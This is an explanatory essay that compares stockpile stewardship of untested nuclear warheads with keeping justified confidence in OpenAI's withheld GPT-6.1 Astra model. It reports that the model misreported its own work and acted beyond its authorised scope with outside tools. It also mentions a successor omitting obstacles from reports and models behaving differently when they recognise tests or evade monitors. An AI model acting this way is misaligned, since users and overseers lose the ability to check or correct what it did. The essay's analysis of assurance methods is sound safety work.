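# Keeping justified confidence in a shelved AI model that cannot be safely run

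## Shelved models and untested warheads: the background

A shelved model is a finished AI model that its developer keeps but does not release or make available for ordinary use by its own staff. AI developers have no established way of staying confident about such a model over years when nobody runs it freely. The closest precedent is how the United States assesses its nuclear warheads. It has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, but the heads of its weapons laboratories still judge every year whether the warheads in its stockpile are safe and would work. They rely on a programme called stockpile stewardship, which uses inspection, studies of ageing, computer simulation and small experiments instead of full tests.

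### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release on safety grounds. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing hard tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas.

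One was deception. The model did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. The other concerned what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", which is whether a model stays within the task it has permission to do. GPT-6.1 Astra would continue without asking, and at times it used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. The two faults make each other worse because someone who hands a long task to an AI system mostly sees the report at the end. If the model oversteps and then misreports what it did, the user loses the main chance of noticing.

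OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Jain added that OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. An outsider without the underlying scores cannot tell whether the model narrowly missed, as "didn't quite" suggests, or had a more serious problem, as "higher levels of deception" suggests. OpenAI said it would turn to the safety of future models, which it expects to be even more capable. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, pointed out that a later launch remains possible, though this is the reporter's inference and not an announced plan.

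Much of what matters for the long term is not public. In its September statements, OpenAI did not make clear whether staff went on using GPT-6.1 Astra, whether the company has kept the file, who can reach it, or whether any later model descends from it. The release of the next model in the line, GPT-6.2 Astra, does little to answer these questions. OpenAI published its safety document, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main findings. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as people want), but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. These findings compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the model before the one OpenAI withheld, so they don't show how GPT-6.1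 Astra compares with either.

### Four ways of holding a model back

News reports used "shelve", "scrap" and "cancel" interchangeably for the Astra decision. Four different states are worth separating, because each leaves a different amount of fresh evidence about the model:

- Restricted release: the developer lets chosen outside customers run the model, usually on conditions.
- Internal use: only the developer's staff run the model, for instance to write code or do research.
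- Pause: the developer stops training, testing or using the model for a time and intends to resume after a review or a repair.
- Shelving: training has finished, nobody outside has access, staff do not use the model in their ordinary work, and there is no date for its return.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known restricted release. In April 2026 Anthropic released it only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this with OpenAI's 3 September launch of GPT-6 Astra, which went to businesses first so that they could deal with vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability.

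In both of those cases, the worry was what attackers might do with a capable tool, and delay helps because defenders can repair their software in the meantime. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own conduct, and waiting will not change a tendency to misreport. A restricted release also produces evidence every day, because customers run the model on real work and report the faults they find, and the developer can watch for trouble. After a year in storage, a developer will know little more about a shelved model unless it makes a deliberate effort to learn.

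A decision not to release a model does not settle whether the company can use it internally. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a separate alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model could therefore fail the test for release and still be in use inside the company. GPT-6.1 Astra is certainly a withheld model, but it is not publicly known whether it is shelved in the strict sense. A pause that nobody ends also becomes shelving by default, without the preparations that long storage needs.

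### Why keep the file at all

Deleting every copy would end most of the risk, but a developer may still prefer to keep the model. The most obvious reason is money, since training a leading model takes a great deal of computing and storing it costs very little. The model might become usable if the developer later learns to correct the fault or builds protections that contain it.

A model with a known fault is also useful in research. A team with a new method for detecting deception could try it on a model that deceived its testers in well-documented ways, which would be a better test than using a model deliberately trained to misbehave. If a sibling of the shelved model later causes harm, investigators may also want to know whether the fault was already there and what the developer could have seen. Old logs would show only what the model did in the tests run at the time, so investigators would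 need the model itself to test anything else.

Finally, a developer may have promised to keep a model's weights, as Anthropic has done for models it has released or used significantly in-house.

These reasons call for different kinds of confidence. An investigator may only need to know that the file is the original and that some machine can still run it. A developer who hopes to release the model one day needs to know how it will behave, judged by the standards of that time. Keeping the file is a risk whatever the reason, since a thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

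### What a model is, and what running it involves

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text, and later performs tasks, as the developer wants. When training ends, the weights stop changing and are an ordinary file, which does nothing until a computer loads it.

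To run the model, software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a row of numbers. The computer passes these rows through a series of layers, multiplying them by the weights at each layer. At the end it has one score for every token in the vocabulary. If the score of token i is z_i, the usual rule for turning scores into probabilities is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

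where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. Take a vocabulary of just two tokens with scores 2 and 1. At T = 1 the first has a probability of about 73%, and at T = 0.5 about 88%. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation for the next one. When the model works as an agent, other software reads its output for commands, carries them out (a web search, say, or a change to a file) and feeds the results back in as new input.

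A model's output depends on both its weights and its serving stack, which consists of the temperature setting, the chips, the numerical code, the standing instructions and the tools the model can use. Developers put safeguards around the stack, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and monitors that watch what an agent does. They also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, a safeguard that is stored in the weights. How much a model can do also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and extra training that people use to draw out its abilities.

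A developer can check with near certainty that a stored model file is unchanged, but this gives no new information about how the model behaves. Nobody can yet predict what a large model will do in a new situation by reading its weights, so developers ordinarily have to run it to find out. With a shelved model, the developer has decided to restrict such runs.

### How a two-stage warhead works

Weapons engineers can likewise inspect a warhead but cannot observe how it performs. A modern American warhead releases its energy in two stages. The first stage, the primary, contains a plutonium core called the pit, surrounded by chemical explosive. The explosive squeezes the pit until the plutonium sustains a chain reaction, in which neutrons from splitting atoms split a growing number of others. In a process called boosting, the heat fuses a little deuterium and tritium gas, two forms of hydrogen,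 releasing extra neutrons that split more of the plutonium. Energy from the primary then compresses and ignites the second stage, the secondary, which supplies most of the explosive force.

If the primary releases somewhat less energy than it should, it may fail to set off the secondary properly, and the warhead then loses most of its force. A small decline in one part can therefore have a very large effect on the whole warhead or none, depending on how much margin there was.

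A warhead also contains thousands of ordinary parts, such as detonators, batteries, switches and gas valves. Engineers can test these as often as they like, and can fly a missile carrying a warhead with inert material in place of its nuclear material. But they cannot reproduce the full sequence, from compressed plutonium through boosting to the burning of the secondary, without a nuclear explosion.

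### How the United States came to rely on stewardship

Between 1945 and 1992 the United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, two dozen of them jointly with Britain. Most helped to develop new designs or to study the effects of explosions. Only a small share checked whether an older warhead from the stockpile still worked. The last test, Divider, took place in Nevada on 23 September 1992. Nobody planned it as the last, and crews were already preparing another, Icecap. The laboratories have therefore relied ever since on the test results they happened to have when testing stopped. A developer that shelves a model is in a better position, because it can choose when to do so and decide beforehand what to measure.

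Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on nuclear testing in a law that President George H. W. Bush signed in October 1992. The law then allowed up to fifteen more tests, for narrow purposes, before a general stop in 1996. President Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993, and none of the fifteen took place. That November a presidential directive set out how the country would maintain its warheads under a lasting moratorium, and Congress ordered the Department of Energy to set up a stewardship programme, with particular emphasis on preserving the nation's technical competence in nuclear weapons. Legislators already saw that the skills of the people who assess the warheads could decline along with the hardware.

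An argument followed over how small an explosion had to be not to count as a test, and some officials wanted a treaty to allow small ones. Clinton decided in August 1995 that it should allow none. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The text sets no threshold and does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States takes it to rule out any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however little energy it releases.

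Let k be the average number of new splittings that each splitting causes. A reaction that began with N splittings has N × kⁿ in progress after n generations, so it grows only if k is above 1. After fifty generations, the number of splittings falls to about half of one per cent of the original if k is 0.9, and grows more than a hundredfold if k is 1.1. In subcritical experiments, experimenters may blow up plutonium with chemical explosive and measure how it moves, provided k stays below 1 throughout.

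The treaty has never come into force. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and several other states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it either. The United States therefore refrains from nuclear testing as a matter of policy, and that policy has been in dispute again since 2025.

Stewardship rests on four tools. Surveillance means regularly withdrawing sample warheads and taking them apart to look for defects. It began decades before the moratorium but became much more important afterwards. Ageing studies track how plutonium, explosives and plastics change over time, so that the laboratories can anticipate a defect before it appears in a sample. Simulation estimates how a given change would affect a warhead's performance, using computer codes that scientists check against the results of the old tests. Limited experiments, including subcritical ones,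 supply measurements where the codes are weakest. The tools depend on each other. If an inspector finds a crack in a component, scientists have to calculate whether it matters, and they need good data for the calculation to be reliable.

### Two questions about a model in storage

No one appears to have published a proposal to apply stockpile stewardship to withheld AI models. The nearest thing in AI companies' plans is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed the Astra decision, says developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, meaning any training of the most advanced models by trial and reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes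 that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines concern models in training. A stored model poses a different problem, because the argument for its safety may have been sound when it was written but may since have gone out of date.

The first question is whether the four tools carry over to AI models. A model is in some ways much easier to look after than a warhead. It can be copied exactly, and running a copy does not destroy it, whereas a nuclear test destroys the warhead. But the weapons laboratories' simulations start from known physics and the records of a thousand explosions. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting a large model's behavior from its weights, and a developer that shelves a model soon after finishing it may have only weeks of test results.

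The second question is whether time on the shelf weakens assurance by itself. Plutonium changes as it ages, and half of any quantity of tritium decays in about twelve years. Properly stored weights do not change. But a claim such as "this model cannot do serious harm behind these safeguards" also depends on the people who test the model, the methods they have and the attackers they expect. If elicitation improves for three years while the model is shelved, the old tests may understate what it can do.

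## Stating what must stay true, and by what margin

When the head of a weapons laboratory declares confidence in a warhead, that could mean confidence that it will explode or that it won't, and a design change that helps with one can harm the other. American policy therefore makes two separate claims. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, states that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and must never detonate otherwise.

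The two claims have very different standards. The required reliability is often 0.9 or above on a scale from 0 to 1, according to *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons* by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Planners can therefore accept up to one failure in ten. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) gives the limits for "never". In normal conditions, a weapon may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of exploding prematurely over its lifetime. In a credible accident, the limit is one in a million. If the chemical explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must also be no more than one in a million.

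A laboratory would have to watch billions of weapons to show this by counting failures, so engineers argue from the design instead. A modern firing set contains two independent "stronglinks", switches that let energy through only after a unique signal. It also contains "weaklinks", parts that are needed for detonation and break early in a fire or crash. For work on the weapons, the Department of Energy requires one measure that interrupts every credible path to an accidental detonation, and a second, independent measure in case the first fails. Suppose each barrier fails one time in a thousand. If the failures are unrelated, both barriers fail together one time in a million, but if a single fault can disable both, they still fail together one time in a thousand. Much of the work of justifying "never" is therefore showing that the barriers are independent.

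### Four claims about a shelved model

A shelved model has no counterpart to a warhead's "always" requirement, because nobody is relying on it to work. If the file failed to load in five years' time, the developer would lose an asset and researchers would lose a specimen, but no one would be harmed. Assessors need an upper bound on the model's danger. With a warhead, they worry chiefly that it will perform worse than they think, whereas with a shelved model they should worry most that it can do more than they think.

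The bound consists of four claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

| Claim | What the developer asserts | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| File | The stored weights are exactly the ones it tested | Corruption, tampering or a mix-up of versions |
| Custody | Nobody without authorisation can run the model | Theft, a forgotten copy or a careless grant of access |
| Capability | The most that anyone could get the model to do lies below a stated limit | Weak testing, or a limit in the wrong place |
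| Behaviour | It knows how the model acts under stated safeguards | A situation that the tests left out, or a model that acts differently when it recognises a test |

These claims are easy to confuse. For instance, an intact file doesn't rule out a stolen copy. Capability and behaviour also need separate claims because a theft affects them differently. A thief would run the weights without the developer's monitors and classifiers, and could train away the model's refusals. This would immediately invalidate the behaviour claim, which holds only under the stated safeguards. The capability claim would still hold, provided the developer had tested the model with its refusals removed.

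Developers can't make a useful capability claim about some models. A developer that shelved a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra could not argue that the model's hacking ability was too slight to matter, so it would have to rely on custody.

### How the laboratories calculate a margin

In the 1990s the weapons laboratories were doing plenty of research but had no agreed method for relating it to the condition of a particular warhead. In 2001 Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, which design the nuclear parts of American warheads, began to develop one, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (Goodwin and Juzaitis, 2006), drafted in 2003 by two senior managers, presented QMU as an adaptation of standard engineering practice.

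Experts begin by dividing the explosion into stages and identifying the points the weapon must get through, which they call gates. For each gate, they choose a quantity to measure and set the threshold it must reach. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, reviewed the method for JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, and compared a gate to ignition in a petrol engine. The fuel doesn't burn if the spark has too little energy, but once the spark has enough, adding more makes almost no difference. Weapons scientists call the steep drop in performance around the threshold a cliff. QMU suits systems with cliffs because an assessor mainly needs to know which side of the threshold the system is on and by how much.

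That distance is the margin, M. If V is the best estimate of the lowest value the quantity will take in normal operation, and T is the best estimate of the threshold, then

M = V − T

Both estimates may be wrong. Let U₁ be how far the true value might fall below V, and U₂ how far the true threshold might lie above T. The total uncertainty is

U = U₁ + U₂

and the last step is to divide M by U. If the result is above 1, the lowest credible value still clears the highest credible threshold.

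The National Academies' *Overview*, the opening chapter of an evaluation of QMU that Congress ordered, works through an example with a detonator. Tests show the detonator needs 100 volts, give or take 5. Engineers build a firing system that supplies 150 volts, give or take 10, so M is 50 volts, U is 15 volts, and M/U is 3.3. In the worst case, the system supplies 140 volts to a detonator that needs 105, which leaves 35 volts to spare.

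For a warhead's most important gate, the quantity is the energy the primary releases, and the threshold is the least energy that will drive the secondary properly. Estimates of both come from simulation codes, old test results and expert judgement, and few of those tests were near a threshold.

U is itself an estimate, so a ratio barely above 1 is not enough unless U is a firm outer limit on the error. If U is one standard deviation of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a ratio of 3 gives better than 99.8% assurance. Eardley and colleagues express this as a ratio of 2, because they subtract U before calling the remainder a margin. If large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies, the ratio has to be much higher.

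Eardley and colleagues heard that most of the failure modes studied had ratios between 2 and 10. One component of one weapon had an unsatisfactory ratio, and its designers planned a change that would raise the ratio considerably but make another part slightly worse. QMU is best at directing money and attention to the weakest known point, where the laboratory can either widen the margin or do research to reduce the uncertainty.

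### What the reviewers criticised

The National Academies' *Summary* calls QMU sound and valuable, but the academies and other reviewers found several weaknesses that anyone borrowing the method would also face.

The ratio depends heavily on how assessors combine the uncertainties. Simple addition gives 15 volts for the detonator and a ratio of 3.3. If the two errors are independent, a common alternative is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 11 volts and raises the ratio to 4.5 on the same evidence. The laboratories also defined U differently. The National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU* records that Los Alamos used two standard deviations in the 2007 assessment and Livermore used one, so identical data would have given Los Alamos half Livermore's ratio. *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, had already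 found that Livermore had only limited scientific support for its way of combining uncertainties. Los Alamos preferred not to calculate a single ratio, partly because it feared customers would think the method more formal than it was.

A single figure can also reflect different kinds of doubt. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* contrasts two imaginary stockpiles. In the first, loose manufacturing causes 10% of the devices to fail. In the second, the devices are all alike, and gaps in scientific knowledge leave a 90% chance that all of them work and a 10% chance that none do. Using two devices instead of one raises the chance of at least one success from 90% to 99% in the first stockpile but doesn't change it in the second. Copies of an AI model are like the devices in the second stockpile. They all have the same weights, so a developer that has misjudged what the model can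 do is wrong about every copy.

Experts use their judgement at almost every step, from choosing the gates to setting the thresholds. Eardley and colleagues suggested measuring how good that judgement is by counting the nuclear tests that surprised the people who planned them. From informal conversations, they guessed that about 24 out of nearly 1,200 had, or 2%, and proposed that a historian work out the true number. For comparison, they noted that NASA once put the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at one in a hundred thousand, when the actual rate was between 1% and 2%. An AI developer could build a similar record by having its experts write down a prediction before each major evaluation.

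The most serious weakness is that a ratio covers only the failures that somebody has thought of. The National Academies found the laboratories' list of gates incomplete and warned that improving one margin could cause a failure nobody was watching for. For example, a change that increases yield could make an accidental explosion more likely. Goodwin and Juzaitis proposed "red teams", separate groups with the authority to question everything and do their own work. Eardley and colleagues accepted that the method could miss a failure mode, but argued that this should not halt stewardship, since people can invoke "unknown unknowns" against anything short of new nuclear tests.

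Applying QMU to a shelved model is also difficult because the laboratories developed it mainly to show that a weapon would work, whereas the claims about a model concern safety. The National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* reports that in the 2007 assessment the laboratories had not yet applied the method to safety, security or human factors, although Los Alamos had tried a shortened version on the accident safety of an old bomb. The precedent is therefore strongest for showing that a system will work when needed (the "always" requirement), which a shelved model doesn't need to do.

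### A capability margin for a model

AI companies already use something like gates. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need stronger protection. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Having such a tier is close to the capability claim for a shelved model.

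Most of the thresholds are described in words. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons begins where a model can meaningfully help novices create a known threat. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible, while METR singles out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. To calculate a margin from such a description, a developer has to choose a test that stands in for the danger and decide what score would signal trouble. OpenAI uses tests that it calls proxies. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a new tier, but a high score doesn't prove that it has.

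With a model the danger lies above the threshold, so the margin is the threshold minus the score. The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real model. A developer decides that a score of 50% on a capability test would mark the start of serious danger. On the day of shelving, the model scores 20%. The developer puts the uncertainty at 15 points, of which 10 allow for abilities that its testers failed to bring out and 5 for having put the danger line too high. Then

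M = 50 − 20 = 30
U = 10 + 5 = 15
M/U = 30 / 15 = 2.0

In the worst case the developer allows for, the model's true score is 30% and the danger begins at 45%, which still leaves a gap of 15 percentage points.

On a test of 200 separate tasks, chance alone produces a standard error of about 3 points at this score level, and a longer test would reduce it. The larger doubt is whether the testers drew out the model's full capability. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability, because better tools and techniques may bring out more later. The test is therefore more likely to underestimate the model's capability than to overestimate it, and a symmetrical "plus or minus" would understate that danger. The 5 points for the danger line are harder to defend than the margin on the score, because they rest on a judgement about how test scores relate to harm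 in the world, which nobody can check by letting the harm happen.

If the developer could be wrong by at most 15 points, a ratio of 2.0 is reassuring. If 15 points is instead one standard deviation of a normal distribution, there is about a 2.3% chance that the model is already over the threshold. To reach the one-in-a-million standard that applies to warhead accidents, the developer would have to cut U to about 6 points. Even then, the result would depend on the shape of the distribution's far tail, where there are no data. So a capability margin can support a claim that danger is unlikely, but nothing as strong as the "never" claim for warheads. The ratio of 2.0 also applies only to the day of shelving, since U can grow while the file is in storage.

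OpenAI also uses the term "safety margins", though without a ratio. In some cases it has treated a model as having crossed a threshold, without direct evidence that it had, because it could not rule out the possibility. In QMU terms, it acted as though M/U had fallen to 1 or below. The same rule would suit a shelved model, and it is easier to apply there because no customers are waiting for the product.

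### Claims that have no threshold

The other three claims don't fit the formula. The file claim doesn't need it, since the stored weights either match the original or they don't.

Custody is closer to the "never" claim for warheads. A developer can't measure the probability of theft by an attacker it knows nothing about, but it can list the barriers and check whether one fault would defeat several of them. OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls that include approval by more than one person. If a single administrator can change the approval rules and also edit the access logs, compromising that administrator defeats both protections. Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities as if they were independent also understates the risk, because a thief, unlike lightning, looks for the weakest barrier.

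Behaviour is the hardest of the four, and it matters most for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld partly for deception. A developer can count how often a model misreports its work in a set of tests, but nobody has identified a rate of false reports below which a model is safe and above which it is dangerous. The harm from a false report depends on what the report was about, and the measured rate varies with the choice of tasks. A model that can tell when it is being tested may also behave better in tests than elsewhere, so the measurement error would depend on the trait the developer is trying to measure.

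Company frameworks are least developed in this area. OpenAI describes its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. The second tier covers models that can reliably evade detection across a range of evaluation methods, so a clean test result for such a model would mean little. OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation is also exploratory. It expects monitoring after release to be more useful there than testing beforehand, but a shelved model is never released, so it would never be monitored this way.

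A developer can still make a claim about the model's behaviour if the claim is narrow. Another team could check that "in these 500 tasks, with these tools and this monitor, the model misreported its work in 4% of cases, and the monitor caught nine out of ten of them" (these figures are also invented), whereas "the model is honest" has no clear test. The developer is claiming to know how the model behaves, not that it behaves well. It can design safeguards around a fault it has measured well, but a model with a better average and a few unexplained lapses might be harder to contain.

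### Joining the claims in a safety case

Four separate claims are not enough to show that keeping the model is acceptable. Eardley and colleagues made a similar point about warheads, writing that confidence "is not a number like M/U". A safety case supplies the missing argument. It starts with one overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. A margin can be evidence for one part of the argument without replacing the whole argument.

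For a shelved model, the overall claim might be that keeping it creates no unacceptable risk of severe harm. OpenAI counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident as severe, and its definition of the risks explicitly includes those from storing a model. But the assessment process it describes applies to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. As worded, only the security rules for unreleased weights would cover a model that has never been deployed.

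The model could cause severe harm in two main ways. A thief could run it, which would cause severe harm only if custody had failed and the model's capability was above the limit. Or the developer's own staff could run it for a test, which would cause severe harm only if the capability claim was wrong and the safeguards failed. Each route has two barriers, much as the Department of Energy requires for work on warheads. The file claim supports the barriers on both routes, because every test result describes one particular set of weights. If the developer has to give up the capability claim, each route has only one barrier left.

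The barriers are not fully independent either. A model that is better at hacking than its developer believes is also better able to break out of software safeguards during a test, so a single mistake about capability could defeat both protections on that route. The safety case should state this dependence, and the developer might address it with a barrier that doesn't rely on software, such as a test computer with no physical connection to any network.

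The case also has to state what would make it invalid. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it writes down its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. In the illustrative example, the developer allowed 10 points for abilities that its testers had missed, so it could write that the capability claim no longer holds if a new elicitation method raises a comparable model's score by more than 10 points.

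## What to record and store before shelving

A safety case for a shelved model draws on tests that the developer ran before shelving it. Afterwards, assessors can add evidence only through restricted runs, so details that nobody recorded beforehand may be expensive or impossible to recover. The American nuclear weapons programme has worked under this constraint since 1992. It still uses its archive of nuclear tests to judge today's warheads, but gaps in its knowledge of one secret material helped to delay a warhead by a year.

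### The archive of nuclear tests

The laboratories can't repeat the old underground tests under the moratorium, so they keep reusing the measurements from them. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) describes experiments that combine this old data with new measurements to check the computer codes behind each certification. If a code can't reproduce the measurements from an old test, scientists can tell without a new explosion that something in the code is wrong.

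Researchers can also use old measurements to answer questions that nobody asked at the time. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Information Issue* (2021) describes how scientists found historical documents they had not seen before and applied modern data analysis to them to better understand the Trinity test of 1945, the first nuclear explosion. According to the laboratory, a project that began early in the Covid-19 pandemic produced 46 papers of new research on the wartime bomb programme's experiments. Work like this depends on original readings, because a report that gives only conclusions leaves little to reanalyse.

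People also have to be able to find the records. Los Alamos National Laboratory keeps tens of millions of items in a research library it founded in 2019. *The knowledge issue* (2026), published by the laboratory, reports that staff calculated one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index eight decades of documents. Older text-recognition software often misread the scanned pages, so they were poorly indexed. The laboratory now has an AI search tool, Terrier, which covers more than two million documents and answers questions with results from them.

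Production records can be as valuable as test results. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the pits in today's stockpile between 1952 and 1989, and its staff documented their work throughout. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of their data, notebooks, welding procedures and drawings in a Denver vault. Los Alamos, which now makes new pits, still consults the plant's records.

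### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a US Navy warhead carried on submarine-launched missiles. Officials have called it an "interstage material". According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, outside experts take this to mean that it sits between the warhead's two stages and turns into a superheated plasma that sets off the second. They also think it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid made mostly of gas. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s. The government later ended production and dismantled the facilities, apart from a small pilot plant.

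In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, which required new Fogbank. GAO found in its March 2009 report (GAO-09-385) that the NNSA had kept few records of how to make Fogbank, and that almost everyone who knew how had retired or left. The NNSA recognised the risk and planned to build a new plant early enough to relearn the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute.

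It carried out none of them properly. The new plant opened about a year late because of an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules, which halved the two years that the agency had allowed for trial production. Work at the pilot plant lapsed after 2003, when the NNSA moved the money to other warheads, and resumed only in 2004. The agency had dropped the substitute at the start because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. Los Alamos could not then show conclusively through simulations that another material would work in exactly the same way, and the Navy preferred Fogbank because it had a record in nuclear tests, which a substitute lacked and could not acquire under the testing moratorium.

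In March 2007, the agency discovered problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million for the production problems, $23 million for a substitute after all, and $24 million for keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready during the delay.

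TWZ summarises an account of the technical cause that Los Alamos published in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but their version produced a purer material than the original, and Fogbank needed one of the impurities to work as intended. The original makers had never specified or monitored that impurity because their cruder purification happened to leave enough of it behind. After discovering this, investigators changed the process to restore it.

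The NNSA denied in a statement that it had lost the recipe for Fogbank. It said that any new production line for such a complex material would meet difficulties, but conceded that the departure of experienced staff had made the job harder. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group that reprinted the statement in its *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), argued that poor planning and management did at least as much damage as the loss of trained people.

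These accounts are compatible. The agency may well have had the whole written recipe, but the recipe left out something important. Better planning would have given staff more time to discover the omission, and GAO noted that the plant opening and the warhead were delayed by almost exactly the same amount of time. But planning could not have filled the gap in the records, because the people who wrote them didn't know anything was missing.

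### Skills that nobody wrote down

Sociologists use the term tacit knowledge for skill that people have but have never put into words. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), that nuclear weapons depend heavily on it. If designers die without training successors, they argued, a country would have to reinvent much of what those designers knew, and even a test ban could cause some of this loss. According to an article on the thesis in The Independent, some laboratory procedures are so hard to convey that even an experienced scientist needs personal instruction or long trial and error to learn them.

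The main objection is that people can relearn lost skills. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis asked how essential tacit knowledge is to making nuclear weapons, and listed more tangible requirements such as uranium or plutonium, physicists, processing plants and money. A country with all of these could experiment until it succeeded. According to the article in The Independent, people could reinvent the weapons, but this would be much harder than is commonly thought. Fogbank partly supports the objection, since a largely new team learned to make it.

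But that team could make a batch, examine it and try again. Designers under a moratorium can't explode one warhead after another, so they have no comparable way to relearn how to judge a design. The staff who inherit a shelved model will be between these two cases. They can practise on other models, but they will have few chances to learn how the shelved one behaves.

The United States has no reliable estimate of what it will cost to maintain its scientific workforce for the stockpile. For a twenty-year plan finished in 2024, the NNSA asked its sites how much they would need for scientific staff beyond existing budgets. The sites said they would need $1.2 billion a year, which GAO reports was more than the agency had expected to spend on extra staff, equipment and facilities combined. The laboratories had also interpreted the question differently. Officials considered the figures unreliable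 and left them out of the plan, which ranked 46 investments in facilities. After GAO recommended a proper analysis in July 2026, the NNSA outlined steps for doing one. The agency has planned its buildings in much more detail than its staffing, although Congress set up stewardship partly to preserve expertise. This does not prove that the scientists' skills have declined.

### What to keep with a model

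A developer should keep the original evidence as well as the conclusions, and record test conditions even when they seem unimportant. For a shelved model, this baseline record has nine parts.

| What to keep | Why a later team needs it |
|---|---|
| Final weights and earlier checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Every test result refers to the final weights, and checkpoints can show when a fault appeared |
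| Tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) | The wrong one gives the model garbled input |
| Serving stack | Different code, settings or chips can change the output of the same weights |
| Prompts and tools | Testers need them to set up the same task again |
| Raw transcripts | Graders can mark the old answers again by new standards |
| Internal activity on a fixed set of texts | Engineers can check whether a rebuilt stack does the same calculation |
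| Failed tests | Later testers can see which attacks worked and which attempts to draw out an ability did not |
| Safeguards, including the weights of any monitoring model | The behaviour claim holds only with these protections in place |
| Interviews with the builders | People remember doubts, shortcuts and surprises that never reached a document |

A small mistake in the technical setup can be harder to spot than a large one. A tokenizer gives each token a number, which the model uses to look up a row in a table within its weights. If a replacement tokenizer numbered every token differently, the output would be nonsense and the team would notice at once. If the replacement differed only in how it handled spaces, the model might still write fluently but do worse on hard tasks. Assessors could then mistake a software fault for a lack of ability.

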